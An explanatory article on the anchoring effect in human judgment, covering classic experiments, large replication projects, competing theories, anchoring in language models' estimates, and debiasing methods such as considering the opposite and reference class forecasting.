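# Anchoring and adjustment: how a starting number shapes an estimate, from the wheel of fortune to AI forecasts

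## What the anchoring effect is, and which versions of it replicate

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered. People who first consider a high number tend to give higher estimates than people who first consider a low one, even when they know the number was picked at random. Psychologists call the first number the anchor, and they measure the anchoring effect by giving different anchors to different groups and comparing the groups' estimates.

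The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in the 1970s through their work on the shortcuts people take when they judge uncertain quantities. Researchers have since run hundreds of anchoring experiments, but they have used the word "anchoring" for several different procedures, some of which have replicated much better than others.

### The experiments of 1974

The best-known anchoring experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that he and Tversky had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the wheel's number was higher or lower than the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They were then told to estimate that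 percentage by moving up or down from the wheel's number. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, though later work on incentives has complicated that result.

A gap of 20 percentage points means little without the distance between the anchors. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a measure that takes account of it, the anchoring index:

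anchoring index = (median estimate of the high-anchor group − median estimate of the low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the groups' estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Some of the wheel's effect may come from the instructions, which told people to start from the wheel's number.

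An anchor need not come from outside. Tversky and Kahneman also gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Nobody can finish the multiplication in five seconds, so a student would presumably do the first few steps and extrapolate. Three steps into the descending version the running product is already 1,680, while three steps into the ascending version it is only 24. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups fell far short, and the group with the lower starting point fell shorter. (There is no anchoring index to compute here, because no one knows where each student stopped multiplying.)

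Tversky and Kahneman used the same idea to explain some errors about probability. Maya Bar-Hillel had found that most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 per cent red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red. The first bet wins with probability 0.48 and the second with 0.50. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the 90 per cent chance of each draw and do not adjust down far enough. They thought people overrate plans in which many likely steps must all succeed for the same reason. Because nobody varied the anchor, this is an interpretation of Bar-Hillel's result rather than a separate measurement of anchoring.

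Their last experiment comes closer to a test. It compared two ways of asking for a forecast, using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people in one group named a value that they thought had a 10 per cent chance of being too high, or one that had a 10 per cent chance of being too low. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the truth lay on one side of each. Both tasks measure the same belief, so the second group's odds should have been about 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the first group had started from a best guess and adjusted too little, which makes a range too narrow, while the second had started from the value in the question or from even odds. Neither group was well calibrated. Events that the first group considered 10 per cent likely happened 24 per cent of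 the time, and events that the second group considered 34 per cent likely on average happened 26 per cent of the time.

### When moving toward a number is a mistake

People often have good reason to move toward a number they have just heard. If someone who has counted the words on a page says there are about 90, an estimate that follows the count is better than one that ignores it. How far to move depends on how much the source knows. The error is only the part of the shift that the anchor's information doesn't justify, so when the anchor carries no information, the whole shift is an error. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) builds this into its definition of anchoring as the influence of "random and uninformative starting points".

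Many experiments do not meet that definition cleanly. A person asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1830 might well suppose that the questioner chose 1830 for a reason, and that the answer lies somewhere near it. A hint, or another participant's guess, invites the supposition openly. The wheel was a better test for exactly this reason: people who watch a wheel spin have no grounds for thinking that its resting place has anything to do with the United Nations. (The rigging does not spoil this, as the participants did not know of it, and the two stopping points had nothing to do with the answer either.)

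An experiment can reproduce a large shift toward an anchor without showing how much of the shift was a mistake.

### Standard anchors

The procedure with the strongest record is standard anchoring, in which people judge, or are told, whether a quantity is above or below an anchor, and then estimate it. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested it in *Investigating variation in replicability*, a coordinated project now known as Many Labs 1. Teams used the same computerised materials to test 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from elsewhere. Participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Before each estimate, they were told either that the quantity was greater than a low anchor or that it was less than a high one. For Everest, they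 were told that the mountain is taller than 2,000 feet or that it is shorter than 45,500 feet.

Klein and colleagues reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect was 1.17 for the distance to New York, 1.79 for Chicago's population, 2.23 for Everest's height and 2.42 for births. All 36 samples showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction on every question. Few findings in psychology replicate this consistently. Two other effects tested in the same project, from subtle exposure to flags and to money, were roughly zero.

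The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. Klein and colleagues compared their figures with an original effect of 0.93 and concluded that the 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman had understated the effect. But they derived the 0.93 from a correlation averaged over 15 questions in a study with a different design, so the figures are not quite comparable. The anchors were also true statements, so someone with no idea how many babies are born in a day learns a little from being told that the number is above 100. Many Labs 1 shows that standard anchors reliably move estimates across countries and settings, but it is much less informative about how irrational that movement is.

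Pooled data from other laboratories support the same conclusion. For *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (2022), Röseler, Weber and colleagues gathered every open anchoring dataset they could find that used at least two anchors, and added unpublished data from their own files and from colleagues. The collection holds 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people, from 96 studies and 412 different questions. It is mainly useful for checking whether selective publication has exaggerated the effect, as happens when only successful studies are published. Röseler and colleagues found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with and without a preregistered plan. In *Hanging the Anchor Off a New Ship* (2022), a meta-analysis of this collection, Lukas Röseler and Astrid Schütz also found no sign of reporting bias. Across the 41 studies that asked each person several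 questions, the average effect was 0.70 in units close to Cohen's d.

The largest synthesis so far is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, in which Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten assembled 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from direct comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. Their average is 0.825, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias in this wider literature, which Röseler and Schütz did not find in the open data, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it.

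However, an average over such different experiments does not reliably predict what the next one will find. Schley and Weingarten estimate that about 94 per cent of the variation among their results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling noise. The conditions they associate with smaller or absent effects include random numbers, incidental anchors, and anchors in a different dimension from the answer (a weight before a question about length, say). The preprint version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also describes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which a mismatch of dimension and greater knowledge of the subject each weakened the effect.

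The item about random numbers complicates the textbook story, since the wheel of fortune is the textbook example. If a number that people know is random shifts their estimates less than an unexplained number in a question does, then some of the effect of ordinary anchors is probably reasonable, because people treat the number as a clue. This doesn't show that the wheel result was a fluke. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, recalls that the statistician Andrew Gelman runs the United Nations question as a classroom demonstration and generally finds the effect, though his students get their number on a slip of paper rather than from a wheel.

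### Incidental anchors

An incidental anchor is a number that happens to be present but that nobody asks people to compare with anything. If such numbers shifted estimates, anchoring could affect almost every judgment, since people regularly see numbers in prices, dates and product names.

In an earlier paper, *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues pointed out that previous experiments had either asked people to consider the anchor as a possible answer or used informative anchors. In five studies, they found that an uninformative number could shift a judgment without any comparison question, but only if people paid enough attention to it.

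Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, dropped the requirement that people attend to the number. In one of their three studies, 207 people read about a new smartphone and predicted what share of its sales would come from the United States rather than Europe. Half read that the phone was called the P97, and half that it was called the P17. The P97 group predicted 58.1 per cent on average and the P17 group 51.9, a difference of 0.30 in Cohen's d. The evidence was thin, with a p-value of 0.03 and a confidence interval for d of 0.02 to 0.58. The anchoring index, calculated from averages instead of medians, is about 0.08, less than a quarter of the index for the wheel of fortune.

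For the anchoring experiment in *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the phone study. Their 6,826 participants gave average estimates of 49.87 per cent for the P97 and 48.98 per cent for the P17. The effect size was 0.04, and its confidence interval included zero. Critcher and Gilovich had used pen and paper because they were concerned that the number keys on a keyboard might act as anchors, so 11 of the replication sites did the same. Among the 1,112 participants at those sites, the averages were almost the same, at 53.02 per cent for the P97 and 53.28 per cent for the P17.

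People easily mix up the two Many Labs projects. Many Labs 1 tested standard anchors and found very large effects. Many Labs 2 tested an incidental anchor, a number in the name of a phone, and found almost no effect. Claims that a big replication project failed to find anchoring are about this second result.

In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) started from another of Critcher and Gilovich's findings, that people would expect to pay more for a meal at a restaurant named Studio 97 than at one named Studio 17. Across three studies, incidental numbers had no significant effect, while standard anchors had robust effects. The results with standard anchors largely address the suspicion that the replication failed because of a mistake by the replicators. They concluded that anchoring occurs only where people have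 to think explicitly about the anchor. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps a public record of replications, also counts their paper as a failed replication of a separate 2014 finding, by Kivilcim Dogerlioglu-Demir and Cenk Koçaş, about incidental numbers and what shoppers will pay.

Incidental anchoring might still have a very small effect, since a measured effect of 0.04 in nearly 7,000 people does not rule one out, but it would be too small to matter in practice.

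### Random numbers and prices

What someone would pay for a bottle of wine has no correct answer to look up, which might give an arbitrary number more influence. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested the effect of such a number on prices in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and decided whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for it, under rules that could require them to buy it. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

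This is standard anchoring with a number that everyone knows is meaningless, so it should be strong evidence, but other researchers have mostly found a smaller gap. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis applied the same manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. Maniadis, Lunzheng Li and Constantine Sedikides pooled studies of this type in *Anchoring in economics* (2021) and found a moderate effect on average, with large variation between studies. One possible reason for the variation is whether real money is at stake. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* found a substantial effect of irrelevant anchors when people stated hypothetical prices, but no significant effect when their answers could lead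 to an actual purchase. The MIT students also faced real purchases, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

It seems that arbitrary numbers can shift what people say they would pay, but usually by much less than the threefold gap for the keyboard in the 2003 study suggests.

### Professionals, and differences between people

Experts are not immune to anchoring, though the evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspect and appraise a real house after giving them information packs with different asking prices. The agents' appraisals followed the asking price, and Kahneman later put their anchoring index at 41 per cent, against 48 per cent for business students. Some of that movement was sensible, because an asking price is normally informative. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack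 (2006) avoided this problem by having German legal professionals throw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. Those who threw a 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 gave about five. Neither Many Labs project repeated either study, and Röseler's group later found no expert estimates in the open datasets they were analysing. The best available check is a meta-analysis of legal judgments by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues (2021). According to Palo Alto University's summary, the average effect was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without, with some evidence of publication bias and preliminary signs that legal expertise changes the size of the effect. Anchoring in legal settings therefore looks real on average, but the dice result rests on a small experiment.

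A good deal of research has tried to link proneness to anchoring to intelligence or personality, but existing tests don't measure proneness reliably. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 studies with 9,825 participants. If susceptibility were a stable trait, a person whom the anchor pulls strongly on one question should tend to be pulled strongly on the next, but the average correlation between questions was only about 0.13. At that level, a test of six questions, the typical length, would have a reliability of roughly 0.46, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. In the few studies with better figures, the people who scored as susceptible were mostly just people who gave higher numbers to everything. Röseler and colleagues leave open whether anchoring affects everyone about equally, whether susceptibility changes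 from moment to moment, or whether current methods are too crude to detect a real difference. Until that is settled, a person's score on an anchoring test is no basis for calling them prone to anchoring or safe from it.

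## Why estimates stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman thought that estimates stay near an anchor because people start from it and stop adjusting too soon. Psychologists have since proposed several other explanations, but experiments have cast doubt on most of them. More time or effort should weaken anchoring if people stop adjusting too soon, but it may not help if the anchor changes which facts come to mind, because people may just draw on the same one-sided facts.

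### Insufficient adjustment

According to the insufficient adjustment account, people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon. They test whether the value they have in mind is plausible. If it isn't, they move it some way towards where they think the answer lies and test again. Their estimate is the first value that seems plausible. People who are unsure usually find a range of values plausible, so they stop at the edge of the range nearest the anchor. Wilson and colleagues trace this stopping rule to work by George Quattrone and others in 1984.

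Suppose, to invent an example, that people estimating the share of African countries in the United Nations find anything from 25 to 45 per cent plausible, and that they move five points at a time. Those who start at 65 go through 60, 55 and 50 and stop at 45. Those who start at 10 go through 15 and 20 and stop at 25. The anchoring index is 20/55, or 0.36. (The match with the wheel study's medians is deliberate, so it is not evidence for the account.)

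If everyone is interrupted after two steps, the high starters have reached 55 and the low starters 20, so the gap is 35 points and the index is 0.64. The account therefore predicts more anchoring under time pressure. It also predicts less anchoring among people who know the subject, because the range of answers they consider plausible is narrower. Schley and Weingarten found that knowledge weakened the effect.

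The best evidence for this process comes from self-generated anchors, which are starting numbers that people think of themselves and know to be close but wrong. Epley and Gilovich give the examples of estimating the year George Washington was elected president and the freezing point of vodka. Few people know either answer, but many know that the United States declared independence in 1776 and that water freezes at 0°C, and they can start from those numbers.

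In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) found that people who described their thinking aloud mentioned adjusting only when they had supplied the anchor themselves. Two further experiments had people nod or shake their heads while answering. Nodding should make people more willing to accept the value they are considering, and so stop adjusting sooner. Nodders' answers did stay closer to the anchor than head-shakers', but again only when people had supplied the anchor themselves.

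A later paper by the same psychologists, *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), compared people's estimates with the true answers and found that adjustments from self-generated anchors tend to fall short. Their 2006 paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, traced the shortfall to people stopping once they reach a plausible value, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one.

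The last claim, that effort makes people adjust more, has not replicated well. FORRT lists two replications of the 2006 paper, one failed and one mixed. The mixed one found robust anchoring, but its size did not depend on whether people had a distracting second task, how much they enjoy thinking, or whether they had been warned about anchoring. Norris (2019) revisited an earlier study of 48 people in which a warning had increased adjustment, and found no consistent effect in samples of 207, 195 and 197. People do seem to adjust too little when they start from a number of their own, but there is little good evidence that trying harder makes them adjust more.

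### Selective accessibility

In most anchoring experiments, the experimenter supplies the anchor. For these cases, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation in 1997, called selective accessibility. To decide whether a quantity is above or below an anchor, people first consider whether it might equal the anchor, and they search their memory for facts that fit. Those facts are then easier to recall when they make their estimate, so they base it on a one-sided sample. This explanation does not require people to adjust step by step from the anchor.

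*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which judges who considered a prosecutor's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, even though a computer science student was playing the prosecutor. Eight months out of the 22-month gap between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.36. On the selective accessibility account, a judge who asks whether 34 months is right thinks of what makes the crime serious, and those details are still in mind when the judge settles on a sentence.

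The key evidence came from a word-recognition experiment by Mussweiler and Strack, which Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. They asked some people whether the average annual temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C, and others whether it is above or below 5°C, then showed them words very briefly. The 20°C question made summer words such as "sun" and "beach" easier to recognise, and the 5°C question did the same for winter words such as "frost" and "ski". We would expect this result if each question had brought to mind facts that fit its temperature.

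Other researchers have not been able to reproduce this kind of result. Adam Harris and colleagues reported their attempts in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring* (2019), and Štěpán Bahník published *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* in 2021. Some anchoring researchers now regard selective accessibility as falsified, which may be slightly too strong, since a word-recognition task could miss a real change in what people are thinking about. But without the word-recognition evidence, little favours selective accessibility over its rivals. The failure of incidental anchors fits it well, since people who make no comparison would not search for matching facts, but other accounts can explain that too.

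For some years, psychologists used adjustment to explain self-generated anchors and selective accessibility to explain supplied ones. But in *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that people motivated to be accurate moved further from both kinds of anchor when they were certain which direction to go. If people are unsure of the direction, some will presumably move up and others down, and averaging their estimates will hide the extra adjustment. This might be why paying people for accuracy had made no difference in 1974. The finding also once again made insufficient adjustment a plausible explanation of anchoring in general.

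### The time-limit experiments

The prediction about time pressure is a good way to test insufficient adjustment, because selective accessibility gives no obvious reason to expect the same result. Earlier studies of it gave mixed results, and none had a preregistered plan. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered experiments with 898 people in total. They began by turning the account into a formula:

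distance moved after time t = step size × number of steps completed by time t

An estimate moves away from the anchor only while the person keeps adjusting it. Someone who starts at 65 and adjusts by five points every second has moved 10 points after two seconds and 20 points after four.

In one of the two experiments that used ordinary anchoring tasks, 368 people estimated the height of the tallest redwood, the number of United Nations members and the top speed of a house cat. Before each question they saw a high or low figure, described as another participant's answer. Half of them had seven seconds to respond and took 4.2 seconds on average, while those without a limit took 9.9 seconds. Estimates from the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the gap was not significantly larger under time pressure (p = 0.47).

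In the other, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. Estimates averaged 1,567 km more for rivers with high anchors than for rivers with low ones, although the two sets of rivers were equally long on average. Half the participants had about two minutes for 30 rivers, and half had no time limit. The anchoring effect was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference of only 0.09 in Cohen's d.

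This river study is a weaker test than it looks, because many people with the time limit seem to have answered at a normal pace until time ran out. They reported feeling more time pressure but did not report hurrying more, which was the check Röseler and colleagues had planned to use. The group without a limit took a median of 266 seconds, and nearly all of them finished the 30 rivers, at about nine seconds a river. The limited group took 124 seconds, but most of them got through only 12 to 17 rivers, so they also spent about seven to ten seconds on each.

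The remaining experiments changed how people answered so that they could respond faster, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. In one, 290 people estimated distances between European cities by clicking on a line from 0 to 1,300 km, with the anchor marked on it. They had between 4 and 22 seconds to answer. Their estimates moved away from the anchors. Raising an anchor by 100 km lowered the average estimate by about 56 km. Perhaps people who learned that a distance was above a certain mark clicked somewhere in the middle of the rest of the line. The time limit made no difference, but people could click only in the last two seconds under every limit, so they may have felt equally rushed in each case.

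The smallest experiment had 60 participants instead of the planned 100. They saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds, then chose between two possible counts of the letter b, sometimes after a hint such as "There are more than 15". They had either one second or unlimited time to choose. Hints did not significantly draw people towards the wrong option, and time pressure did not significantly change the effect of the hints. But the results leaned in the predicted direction, and a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

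Pooling all four studies gives a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and anchoring, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. This narrow interval is weak evidence that time pressure has no effect, because two of the studies had no ordinary anchoring effect for it to strengthen, and the river study barely changed the time people spent on each answer. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the redwood study, which had a real difference in speed and a large anchoring effect. But that study excluded 52 people for missing the seven-second limit, and they might have been the ones under most pressure.

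The experimenters also supplied every anchor, so the results provide little evidence about anchors people come up with themselves, as when someone starts from 0°C to estimate the freezing point of vodka. The theory's best evidence comes from those cases. A defender of the theory could reply that adjustment takes well under a second, or that hurried people take their steps faster rather than taking fewer. The first reply is hard to reconcile with the finding that people can report their steps one by one when asked.

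Röseler and colleagues conclude that this version of insufficient adjustment is wrong, but still consider adjustment models the most promising kind. They suggest dropping the assumption that people only move away from the anchor. Someone who starts at 65 might jump to 30, decide that's too low, and come back to 45. Interrupting that person at 30 would leave the estimate further from the anchor, so time pressure need not increase anchoring on average. This would explain the results, but a model that allows movement in both directions will be harder to refute unless it also predicts when people turn back.

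### Other explanations

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon (2012) argued in *A scale distortion theory of anchoring* that an anchor changes how people use numbers without changing their beliefs about the quantity. Someone who has just thought about a raccoon's weight in pounds may feel that 1,000 pounds is a lot, and so give a lower figure for a giraffe even though their idea of the giraffe's size hasn't changed. If so, anchoring should weaken when people answer on a different scale from the anchor's. Schley and Weingarten report weaker effects for anchors in a different dimension, which fits this theory but also fits selective accessibility.

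*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that estimates also stay near the anchor because people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. This aversion could operate alongside any of the other processes.

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues agree that people stop adjusting early but argue that this is not a mistake. In their resource-rational model, each further step takes just as much time as the one before but improves the estimate by less. Suppose an estimate starts 16 points off, each step halves the error, and a step is worth the time only if it removes more than three points of error. The first two steps remove 8 and 4 points, so they are worth taking. The third would remove only 2, so the best policy is to stop while still 4 points off. The model reproduces ten known findings about anchoring. It also predicts that people will rely more on anchors when time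 is more valuable, and Lieder and colleagues found this in their own experiment. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from the usual ones that the result may not be anchoring. Their own null results also count against the prediction, at least for supplied anchors.

Two other explanations are numeric priming, in which merely having a number in mind pulls the answer towards it, and attitude change, in which an anchor works much like a persuasive message. The failed replications with incidental anchors count against the simple form of numeric priming.

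### Language models

Large language models' answers also shift towards anchors. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked 11 models 60 standard anchoring questions, in most cases 100 times with each anchor. The anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering), to 0.62 for a very small Llama model. GPT-4o scored 0.34. These figures are somewhat inflated because shifts away from the anchor also raise the index.

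Those models are now old. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested newer ones on 50 factual questions. The prompts included anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 and described them as the output of a random number generator. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted little. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale, so its answers moved almost as far as the anchors did. Jhang points out that a model that has learned the answer can ignore the anchor. The low scores of the strongest models may therefore reflect what they have learned about these questions rather than how they would handle a question with no known answer.

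Knowledge is probably not the only factor, however. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not their answers were right. In their own experiments, a sentence about a slot machine's number shifted the answers of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These results don't show that models and people anchor for the same reason. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found mostly shifts toward the anchor in six small models and explicitly declines to conclude that they do.

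Among experiments on models, simulated bargaining seems to bear most directly on time and effort. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell goods to another and told some sellers to open above their target price. They scored the buyer 1 for paying its own target price and 0 for paying the most it could accept. High opening prices lowered the score of Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, by 0.41, but lowered that of QwQ, a reasoning model built from it, by only 0.26. The reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o when the buyer's prompt didn't mention the seller's tactic, with drops of 0.40 and 0.38. When the prompt warned the buyer, o1's score dropped by 0.20 and GPT-4o's by 0.32. In one negotiation over an apartment with the warning, the seller opened at $2,850 with both buyers, and GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950.

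The two sets of experiments differ too much to show that thinking longer helps models but not people. Röseler and colleagues randomly gave people more or less time, whereas Takenami and colleagues compared different models, whose training differs in more than the length of their reasoning. A reasoning model also produces a long chain of thought by default, while a person with unlimited time may not use it to reconsider. The experiments also measured different outcomes. An estimate of a river's length can be checked against the true length, but a negotiated price depends on how hard each side pushes, so a buyer who pays more after a high opening offer may have bargained weakly without misjudging what the item is worth.

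A fairer comparison would vary how much one model reasons about ordinary estimation questions. Huang and colleagues came close by telling two small models to set out a standard for their answer and think again before giving it. The index fell from 0.39 to 0.31 for one model and from 0.46 to 0.34 for the other. Simply telling the models to think carefully made almost no difference. With irrelevant numbers, the longer procedure did not help consistently, and one model was clearly affected on 50 per cent of questions, up from 35 per cent. Jhang also cites Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun (2026), who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

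## Reducing anchoring, and choosing a base rate as the anchor

Warning people about anchors or paying them for accuracy has mostly failed to reduce anchoring, which suggests that carelessness isn't the cause. Asking people to argue against the anchor has worked better. Some forecasters instead accept that they will stay near whatever number they start from, and try to start from a good one.

### Warnings, payments and counter-arguments

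In their 1996 studies, Wilson and colleagues warned some participants that a number they had just seen could affect their answers, but their estimates still shifted toward it. People don't seem to notice this pull as it happens, so they may not know how much to correct for it. Norris's larger samples in 2019 also showed no consistent benefit from warnings.

*Cognitive Biases* (2023), by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, reports the test with the largest payments for accuracy. The experiments involved 1,236 university students in Nairobi. In the standard anchoring task, students answered questions such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and the last digit of each student's phone number determined whether the anchor was about 20 or about 80. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a nearly correct answer. Others could earn $130, more than the median student's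 monthly income.

With the small bonus, each extra point on the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points, so an anchor of 80 produced answers about 29 points higher than an anchor of 20. With the large bonus, the students took 24 per cent longer over each question, but the effect was about the same, at 0.51 points. The data rule out a reduction of more than about 0.17 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. The anchor was plainly calculated from a phone number, so the whole shift was an error. Enke and colleagues also see the result as evidence against the resource-rational model, which predicts less anchoring when accuracy pays more.

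The money may have had no effect because the students did not know whether the true answer was above or below their anchor. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson had found that payment helps only people who are certain of the direction. People who are unsure often suspect they have already adjusted too far, so thinking more can move them back toward the anchor. This limits payment as a remedy, because people with no idea of the answer usually don't know which way to adjust.

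Considering the opposite has worked better, though fewer studies have tested it. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked roughly 60 German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car, after suggesting a price of 2,800 marks to some and 5,000 to others. The average valuations were about 2,520 marks after the low suggestion and 3,560 after the high one, an anchoring index (on averages) of 0.47. Other experts first had to give reasons against the suggested price. Their averages were about 2,780 and 3,130, for an index of 0.16, so listing counter-arguments removed about two-thirds of the effect.

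Mussweiler and his co-authors designed this remedy around selective accessibility, but the result does not depend on that theory being right. Asking people for objections to a price also suggests to them that the price is wrong, which gives them the sense of direction that mattered in the payment experiments. The remedy requires a known anchor, and a forecaster who has read a dozen predictions that week may not know which one to argue against first.

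### The outside view

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguished two ways of making a forecast. People who take the inside view think about the details of the case, such as the plan, the obstacles and the remaining steps. People who take the outside view ignore most of those details and look at how similar cases turned out.

Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. The members privately estimated how long they still needed, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

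The 40 per cent and the seven to ten years are base rates, meaning how often, or by how much, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed a procedure for using them, called reference class forecasting. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner present it as a way to exploit anchoring, arguing that people should start from the base rate because they adjust too little from their starting number. They describe how the biographer Robert Caro, who was used to the pace of newspaper work, expected to write *The Power Broker* in about a year, but took seven. He would have had a better starting point if he had used the time other biographers took.

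First, the forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new one. The forecaster then collects the outcomes of those projects and works out their distribution, for example how many ran over budget and by what percentage. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI did this for the British Department for Transport in 2004, using 172 road projects and 46 rail projects. They published the results as uplifts, percentages to add to a planner's cost estimate. The right uplift depends on how much risk of a further overrun the funder will accept:

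| Accepted risk of overrun | Roads | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The 40 per cent in the rail column means that half of the past rail projects exceeded their estimates by more than 40 per cent. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg describes the first use of the table, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The planners estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added about 25 per cent for contingencies, for a total of £320 million. An even chance of staying within budget required 255 × 1.40, or £357 million. To cut the risk of an overrun to one in five, the city needed 255 × 1.57, or £400 million. Edinburgh eventually opened a single, shortened line, so this forecast was never properly tested.

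Flyvbjerg devised reference class forecasting and advises governments on it, so evidence of its accuracy from other people counts for more. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke of Ghent University compared it with the usual project-forecasting methods on data from real projects, in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). It performed best for both cost and time. A fall in overruns after a government adopts uplifts would be weaker evidence, because bigger budgets are harder to exceed. Adding 57 per cent to every rail estimate also doesn't help distinguish good projects from bad ones.

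### Starting from a base rate and adjusting

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments, use a looser version. Philip Tetlock, who ran the research project that identified them, explains it with Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015). To judge how likely it is that a particular American family has a pet, a superforecaster first looks up the share of American households that have one, which was 62 per cent, and only then considers the family's children, house and habits. Tetlock and Gardner give anchoring as a reason for this order, since a forecaster who starts with the family's story may fix on a number it happened to suggest.

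There is some evidence that teaching this helps. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments who took a short training course were roughly 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained forecasters. The course taught people to look for comparison classes, but it also taught several other habits, so the improvement can't all be attributed to base rates. The evidence also comes from Tetlock's own group, though the forecasts were scored against real events.

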